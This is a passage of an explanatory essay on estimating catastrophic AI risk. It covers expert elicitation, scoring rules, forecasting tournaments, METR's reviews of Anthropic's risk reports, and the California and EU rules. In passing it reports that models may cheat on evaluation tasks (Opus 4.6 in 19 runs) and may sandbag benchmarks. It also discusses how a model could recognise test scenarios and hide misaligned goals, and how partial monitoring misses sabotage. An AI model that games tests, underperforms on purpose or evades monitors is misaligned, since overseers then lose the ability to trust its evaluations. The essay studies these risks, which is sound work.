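and the score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $D$ at least this large. With 20 seed questions, the truth should fall outside an expert's 90% range about twice. If it falls outside six times, evenly split between too high and too low, the score is about 0.10. If it falls outside ten times, the score is about 0.00014. The first expert therefore gets more than 700 times the weight of the second if their ranges are equally narrow, and with a cutoff of 0.05 the second gets none.

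The calculation ignores experts' reputations, and the experts don't have to meet, so rank and group pressure have little influence. Experts still anchor on familiar figures, but those who stay too close to them will often give ranges that miss the true value, which reduces the weight their answers receive. Nuclear regulators and scientists studying ice sheets have used structured methods of this kind, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes them as standard in high-stakes fields. The main weakness is that the seed questions have to resemble the real ones.

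The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) relies more on discussion. Experts study the question and write down private estimates. They then see everyone's estimates, usually under code names, and discuss why the estimates differ. Each expert privately revises their own, and the analyst combines the revised estimates. For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Asking for the bounds first makes experts less likely to anchor on their best guess and set the bounds too close to it.

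Experts give their first estimates privately, so the analyst has a record of what they thought before a senior colleague spoke. A confident director may still influence the others during the discussion, but nobody has to concede or hold out in public. Discussion also corrects misunderstandings. If one expert has assumed that filters are on and another that they are off, averaging their numbers would produce an estimate for neither case.

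In a Delphi study, experts send in their answers and reasons without meeting. The organisers return a summary with the names removed, and the experts revise their answers over two or more rounds. The anonymity prevents experts from deferring to a boss. From the second round on, however, the group's answer becomes an anchor, and experts may move towards the middle because they have learned something or because they dislike standing out. Organisers can keep the first-round answers to measure how far the group moved, but they can't tell from the numbers alone why it moved.

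None of these procedures corrects an error that all the experts share. If 20 employees of one company trust the same flawed test, keeping their answers private won't remove the test's error from their estimates.

### Scoring rare events

To check forecasts, an organisation needs a score. Suppose someone gives an event a probability $f$, and let $o$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common scores are

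$$\text{Brier} = (f-o)^2 \qquad \text{Log} = -\left[o\ln f + (1-o)\ln(1-f)\right]$$

and a lower score is better for both. Both are "proper" scores, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. They differ a great deal, though, in how much they punish a bad forecast of a rare event.

If the true probability is $p$, a forecast of $f$ makes the expected Brier score worse by $(p-f)^2$. The expected log score gets worse by

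$$p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Suppose the true risk is 1% and someone says 1 in 100,000, as NASA's managers did. Compared with saying 1%, this raises the expected penalty by about 0.0001 under the Brier score and about 0.06 under the log score. Saying 2% also raises the Brier penalty by 0.0001, but it raises the log penalty by only about 0.003. The Brier score therefore penalizes understating the risk by a factor of 1,000 no more than overstating it by a factor of two, whereas the log score penalizes the understatement about 19 times as much.

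The Brier score also gives experts little reason to report small probabilities honestly. A manager who privately believes a risk is 1% can report 1 in 100,000 and expect to lose almost nothing, so even a slight wish to please the boss could outweigh the penalty. The log score gives a stronger reason to be honest, but anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, and one surprise can decide the ranking of a whole group. Organisers often deal with this by setting a minimum allowed probability, which is awkward when the subject is very small probabilities.

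Changing the scoring rule doesn't add evidence, either. If 100 independent events each have a true risk of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none happens. In that case, a forecaster who said 1 in 100,000 for every event scores better than one who correctly said 1%, under either scoring rule.

### The tournament of 2022

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas to catastrophic risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants forecast alone, then in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed groups, typically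 spending dozens of hours on the task.

The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The organisers counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The superforecasters gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe by 2030, which meant AI killing at least a tenth of humanity.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. They think this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people were looking for confirmation on questions where the answer was unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme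 short-range ones, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

Beliefs about when powerful AI would arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to do all human work had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Under this shared assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'. Many of the sceptics' written arguments were about the difficulty of killing people in remote places, much like Marcus's objection to the estimates from Anthropic's staff.

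How the experts were recruited may explain some of the remaining difference. According to the tournament report, as quoted in a reader's comment on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement were already worried about AI. The organisers had also given participants a list of seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

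These figures are out of date, because participants made their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. More recent forecasts are less structured. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites users of the forecasting site Metaculus, whose mean probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three of those percentage points.

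The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The institute asked them to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI in that period at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. So much of the dispute was about how soon things could go wrong, which matters to a company deciding whether to release a model this year.

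### Surveys, and how the wording matters

Surveys reach far more people than tournaments but get much less thought from each. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In the best-known result, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites this figure. On other questions in the survey, as many as 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

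The wording had an even larger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

In the 2022 edition, one group of respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI. The second event is included in the first, so it can't be more probable, but its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. Only about 150 people answered each question, so chance could explain some of the difference. Naming a cause may also have raised the second group's estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine.

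The answer format also affects estimates. In an experiment with members of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they gave odds after seeing examples such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Experts may be less easily influenced, but asking for a percentage encourages answers between 1 and 99.

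Two 2021 surveys of people working on long-term AI risk may show the same effect among specialists. One asked respondents to fill in a probability, and their median was 30% for a drastic loss of the future's value because AI systems didn't do what people wanted. The other gave respondents a list of probabilities, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, and their median was 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way, including through misuse. The groups and definitions also differed, so the list may not be the main reason for the lower median.

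Survey results also depend on who answers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This could mean that studying the arguments makes people more worried, or that people who are already worried are more likely to study them. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show whose estimate to trust.

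### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent exercise, a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The study had three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The organisers divided AI risk into 24 kinds, and each expert rated only the kinds they knew about. For each kind, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the next five years.

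The experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. That estimate fell to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, and the estimate for misalignment fell by eight points to 9%. No estimate fell below 5%.

These figures are thousands of times the superforecasters' 1 in 10,000 for 2030, mostly because the Delphi study set a much lower threshold for "catastrophic". The tournament required around 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required only more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. The study's organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause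 more damage than that each year. This suggests that many separate losses could be added together, so some experts may have been thinking of a costly wave of fraud and others of a pandemic.

The answer scale may also have raised the figures. People who divide points among categories tend to spread them too evenly. An expert with no opinion who divided them equally among five levels would give catastrophe a 20% probability. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as average beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They also warn against combining the 24 probabilities into a chance that at least one catastrophe happens. A single cyberattack could count under several headings, and the risks are probably correlated.

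The study's comparison between risks is more useful than the probabilities themselves. An expert who overestimates the probability of every catastrophe can still be right that weapons are a greater danger than discrimination. But the study is little help to a developer that wants to know whether its model's risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, because the experts were not asked about a particular model and their estimates are far above that range.

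### Breaking a threat into steps

Analysts can ask experts for the probability of each step that leads to a disaster, instead of the probability of the whole disaster. The most detailed version of this method for AI comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts the nuclear industry's event trees and fault trees to harms that AI could make more likely.

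They start by choosing an attacker, a target and a type of attack, and then divide the risk into four factors:

$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

The analysts first estimate each factor for a world where attackers use almost no AI, relying on past incidents where they can. They then choose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for AI models, and rank its tasks by difficulty. Experts use the IDEA protocol to estimate what each factor would be if the hardest task a model could reliably do were, for example, the tenth on the list. Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values together, repeating this thousands of times to get a range for the total.

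In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, and each attempt has three steps with chances of success of 50%, 20% and 30%. Only 3% of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage, for a total of $60 million. If AI raises the three chances to 60%, 30% and 40%, and the attempts per group to 15, the total rises to $216 million. No single estimate has doubled, but the total is 3.6 times as large. Someone asked only for the total might easily miss how much the increases compound.

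For each draw, the computer takes all the values from one expert. Someone who expects AI to help with one step probably expects it to help with the others, so mixing a pessimist's value for one step with an optimist's for the next would hide how far apart their totals are.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the method in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds for one of nine cyberattack scenarios. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. In the models for seven of the nine scenarios, AI already raised the risk, but the team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures for now.

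The time required is a serious obstacle, because a single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. The team therefore also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts' probabilities mostly matched those of the human experts, but their estimates showed a smaller total increase in risk and less uncertainty. Five simulated experts based on the same model can also share the same mistakes, so agreement among them is poor evidence that their estimates are right.

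The method shares some of the problems of the Reactor Safety Study. To keep the calculation simple, Murray and colleagues assume that there are no routes to harm outside the model, and they ignore some connections, such as more criminals trying an attack once it works more often. They expect their estimates to be too low where rare, enormous losses make up much of the risk. Experts can also make the estimates too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. If a disaster takes five steps, and experts say 15% for each when the true probability is 10%, the product is 7.6 times too high.

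The team also acknowledges that the whole risk model depends on the benchmark scores. If an AI deliberately does badly on tests, every factor based on those scores will be too low at once, and the probability of this happening could matter more than anything else in the calculation. Anthropic's argument has the same weak point in Claim 1. Breaking the estimate into steps makes this easier to see, but somebody still has to estimate how likely an AI is to hide its abilities.

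### Asking underwriters to price scenarios

All these methods require somebody to have thought of the disaster first. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests having writers produce detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results. The writers and underwriters would repeat the process, each learning from the other's work.

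American insurers already estimate losses from precisely specified scenarios. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, the government has asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. This detail lets underwriters calculate losses, because they can look up which insured buildings lie downwind.

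The simplest form of the proposal uses a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period $t$ is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes and $Z_i$ is the loss from each. If a type of disaster happens once in 500 years on average and costs $50 billion each time, the expected loss is $100 million a year. The point of writing more scenarios is to move disasters from the unimagined group, which contributes nothing to the estimate, into the group that underwriters can price.

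Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently. This is sensible, since people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it likely. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. An attack on a Tuesday at 11 is much less likely than an attack at some time that year, so the underwriters need to know whether they are estimating the probability of the exact story or of any similar event.

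The Atlanta exercise is also only a partial precedent, because the government told insurers to assume that the bomb had gone off and asked what it would cost, not how likely it was. Underwriters have plenty of data on the price of buildings but no record of AI sabotage from which to estimate its frequency. They may be better than AI researchers at estimating damage but no better at estimating its probability.

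### Whether short-term skill carries over

If people who forecast the next year well also forecast the end of the century well, we could find the best short-term forecasters and use their long-term estimates. Cooke's weights rest on a similar assumption, that experts who do well on seed questions also do well on the questions of interest. The 2022 tournament allows a limited test, because 38 of its questions have since resolved.

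AI improved faster than either superforecasters or experts expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

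The experts' better forecasts on AI are a weaker reason to prefer them on that subject than they seem, because experts also expected more than superforecasters from climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good argument for polling many people instead of looking for a single good forecaster.

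The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so neither sceptics nor pessimists can cite their group's accuracy as evidence for their long-term estimates. But the test was fairly weak and could have missed a real link, because the groups differed little in accuracy and luck can greatly affect scores on only 38 questions.

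Many of the questions couldn't have settled the matter anyway. Morris notes that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the short term while disagreeing sharply about existential risk. If both groups give an event in 2030 a 40% chance, its outcome can't favour either group's view of 2100. A useful question is one the groups answer differently because they disagree about the later danger. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%, so the outcome of that question will be more informative.

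Skill at short-term forecasting is more relevant to a developer, because much of what a risk rating depends on will be known within months, such as whether outsiders can get past a filter. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions before uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI help. Forecasters who do well on such questions deserve some trust about the next model's safeguards, but much less about superintelligence.

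### The case against numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nothing supports estimates of existential risk. Carpenter and colleagues raise the deeper problem that a probability needs a defined set of outcomes. Regulators know what liver damage from a new drug looks like and only have to estimate how often it happens. With advanced AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong, so it is unclear which outcomes the probabilities should be divided among.

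One reply is to define the harm by its size without specifying how it happens. "More than 1 million deaths caused by an AI system before 2031" is a reasonably clear event even if nobody has imagined what would lead to it. This answers the objection about meaning but not the one about evidence, because the probability assigned to unimagined causes is still mostly a guess. Feynman made such a guess about unknown faults in the shuttle's engines, but he had a record of earlier failures to work from.

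People also may not be able to tell tiny probabilities apart. Morris describes how they tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks them to think about it, and then overestimate its probability. If the same person would say 1 in 1,000 on Monday and 1 in 100,000 on Friday, reporting either number gives a false impression of knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute has been testing comparisons as a remedy, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. A company could also ask for the nearest power of ten, which is precise enough for most decisions.

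Someone who refuses to give a number is still making a judgment about the risk. A manager who would stop a release if the risk were 1 in 100, but approves this one, has decided that its risk is lower than that. Writing the figure down lets a colleague disagree with it. Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction that AI will increase damage "significantly" is very hard to prove wrong, whereas a predicted tenfold increase that doesn't appear would prompt a review. Numbers can also show where people disagree. If two people's overall estimates differ by a factor of 50 and nearly all of the difference comes from one step, they know what to test next.

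These replies justify asking for numbers more than they justify relying on them. An estimate based on component failure rates and one based on 20 people's impressions shouldn't have the same influence on a decision, even if both are 1 in 5,000.

### A confidential poll inside a developer

A developer could use these methods to find out what its staff think its risk rating means and whether they agree with it. Anthropic, which has already surveyed some staff about automated research, could ask the employees who receive the full Risk Report.

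The question would need to specify the harm, the systems, the period and the safeguards. An example is "What is the probability that, between January 1 and June 30, 2027, models this company has already trained will cause more than 50 deaths through actions that nobody intended, with today's safeguards in place?" Since a model could also cause harm by corrupting its successors, a second question would have to cover how much the current models raise the probability of a much larger disaster by 2036. A separate question about the whole industry would keep people's general fears about AI out of the first two answers.

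Staff would answer privately before any discussion, and ideally before anyone knew which release depended on the result. They would then discuss their reasons under code names and answer again. Half of them could give percentages and the other half odds, with both groups shown the same comparison risks. If the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of 100, the company would know that the wording of the question affected the answers more than the staff's knowledge did.

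Leaving off names isn't enough to make answers anonymous. In a team of four, an unusual answer may reveal who gave it, so the company would have to combine small teams before reporting results. Executives who approve the rating shouldn't see individual answers, which an outside organisation could hold instead. A high estimate carries legal risk, so the company would have to decide in advance to keep the answers, whatever they were.

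The company would also need to report how many people didn't reply. If 80 out of 200 people answer and 20 of them put the risk above 1%, the share of all 200 who think so could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. Giving people paid time for the poll and the option to say "I don't know" would probably raise the response rate more than a reminder from the chief executive.

A few seed questions would help with calibration. Staff could predict the next model's score on a test, or the number of serious alerts from the company's monitoring in the next three months, and receive log scores when the results came in. Given the evidence from the tournament, discarding the long-term views of people who did badly on these questions would be a mistake. The scores would be more useful for judging staff's estimates of how well the current safeguards work.

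How a company combines its staff's estimates could change the result as much as how it collects them. Suppose that 90% of the staff estimate the risk at 1 in 10,000 and 10% estimate it at 1 in 50. The median is 1 in 10,000, the geometric mean is about 1 in 5,900, and the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 480. All three are correct summaries of the same poll, so a company could choose whichever sounded best. It would do better to choose the method beforehand and publish the full spread, because readers would want to know that a tenth of the staff thought the risk was 200 times as high as their colleagues did.

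## External review and legal duties

A company that polls its own staff writes the questions and decides which answers to publish. An outside reviewer can check those choices and ask for evidence that the public never sees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed three of Anthropic's risk estimates between October 2025 and May 2026. It agreed with all three conclusions, but its opinion of the supporting argument was lower each time.

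| Review | Access | Conclusion | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Agreed that the risk was very low | Good enough, with three significant issues |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that it was very low but not negligible | Several parts weak |
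| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Survey questions, internal review, other unpublished evidence | Agreed that it was very low | Evidence inadequate |

The May review concerns a different threat from the first two, so the last column doesn't show that Anthropic's work was steadily getting worse.

### What the reviewers found

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted versions of its report. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. That assumption matters because Anthropic checks the reasoning for bad motives. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that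 the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but it had managed only one interview by publication. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was over whether Opus 4 might pursue a bad aim without ever writing about it, which METR considered possible but unlikely. METR was also inconsistent in its own wording, calling the sabotage risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body of the review.

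METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, in March, raised more fundamental disagreements. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave well in them. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

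Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the test result, but it also made METR suspect slightly more that the company's other experiments contained uncaught mistakes. METR also recommended monitoring close to 100% of internal coding sessions, up from 10%. Even a perfect monitor that checks a random 10% of sessions will miss a single act of sabotage 90% of the time.

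METR wrote that it would have been less confident in the rating if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR therefore based its agreement partly on evidence from outside the company's argument.

Anthropic revised the report in response to the first draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommends reading the earlier one, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. A company deserves credit for correcting its report after a review, but readers also need to know how good the report was beforehand, because most of a company's internal decisions never get an outside review.

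### The survey of 16 staff

The May review examined the claim that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The models had reached the top scores on most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

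METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems with this survey, including that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 1 in 10,000 would have ticked the same box. If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, the company could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

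The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this framing a minor issue.

Five of the 16 didn't initially choose the lowest answer; three said a replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

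Checking only the alarming answers biases a survey even if everyone is polite. Suppose four of 16 people think the model could do the job and 12 think it couldn't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Three of the four say yes, and so do three of the 12. If the company questions only the six who said yes, it will find the three false alarms but miss the one person who wrongly said no, so it will report three instead of four.

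One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant issue in its original review, but removed the issue from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

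The missing answer made little difference to the statistics. If the 16 had been a random sample of staff and all had said no, up to about 17% of all staff could still have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. The miscount matters more as evidence of how reliable the company's summaries are, since the public saw only the summary and could not have noticed the mistake.

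METR also doubted that employees can judge how much AI helps them. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. If employees overrated AI in the same way, the results of a survey like Anthropic's would be too alarming. But the trial gives some reason to distrust such impressions in either direction.

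Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research, without explaining why AI research would come first. It also focused on whether models could fully automate research, but progress could still speed up dangerously if models ran every experiment and people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with the "very low" rating, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR calls a problem "critical" only if it makes METR reject the main conclusion, so it called none of these problems critical. A reader who looked only for critical issues would have missed METR's most important finding.

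### When Anthropic must accept a review

Anthropic's policy commits it to an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an independent safety researcher couldn't tell whether to agree with it. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but it had not requested one for the August report when the report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

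Anthropic selects the reviewers, after consulting its board and with the Trust's approval. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and must have no financial stake in the company. The individuals who carry out the review, and their superiors, can't have close personal relationships with Anthropic's employees. Reviewers see everything in the report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

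METR had less freedom in its voluntary reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether in March and May, but didn't. METR did reword one minor point in March to reveal less about the model's training.

METR has since reviewed two parts of the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto and a right to redact, and used neither. This section contains the rating that rose from "very low" to "low", so a lightweight review leaves much for others to check.

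METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement shows a weakness in the policy, which requires a review only if Anthropic first concludes that a model has crossed a threshold. That conclusion is one of the judgments a reviewer would most want to check.

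In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and adds that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

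Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The objection about independence is harder to settle. METR has published criticisms that a compliant reviewer would probably have left out, but it has also accepted Anthropic's conclusion in every review described here except on the early warning threshold. We would see the same record whether the risks were low or METR was reluctant to contradict Anthropic on the most important question.

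### Outside assessment of other developers

METR has assessed other developers, but mostly by testing models or practices rather than reviewing a published risk estimate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally. Few other exercises have put the same question to several companies over the same month.

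OpenAI has worked with METR on evaluations of several models, including GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Outsiders can test what a public model can do, but they can't see how its developer monitors it internally or what the staff believe about it.

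Even a partnership can be fairly limited. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

Other groups grade companies from the outside. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes risk assessment as one of six areas and uses a company survey and an independent panel. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of SaferAI, assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Companies score well in these comparisons for having good procedures, but they can follow those procedures and still get the wrong answer. OpenAI and Google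 DeepMind also mostly publish decisions about thresholds, so a reviewer would need to get an overall probability of catastrophe from them before checking it.

### What the law demands of an estimate

California and the European Union already regulate how developers assess catastrophic risk, and New York will soon join them. None of the three requires developers to publish a numerical probability.

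| Rules | Status on December 5, 2026 | What they demand of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published summary of risk assessments; no materially false or misleading statements |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Probability and severity, in words or numbers; acceptance criteria |
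| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California's |
| US federal arrangement | Voluntary | No published estimate |

Under California's Senate Bill 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its catastrophic risk assessment, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

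The law also forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

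The attorney general would struggle to prove that a rating of "low" is false, because the company never defined the word. The case would be stronger if a confidential poll had shown that most of the technical staff put the risk at 1 in 50. A poll that supported the rating would help the company show good faith. The rule therefore encourages a company to poll its staff only if it expects them to agree with the rating.

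The European rules cover the estimate itself in more detail. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the Act.

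A company that follows the safety chapter must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. Under the code, it can express the result as a range of percentages and euros or as a single word, such as "moderate", so the format of Anthropic's "low" would be acceptable.

The company must also set out in its framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of probability. It leaves a safety margin for uncertainty and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. For example, a company that accepts risks of up to 1 in 1,000, but knows its estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, should stop at an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The code leaves both the limit and the size of the margin largely to the company, subject to the regulator's judgment.

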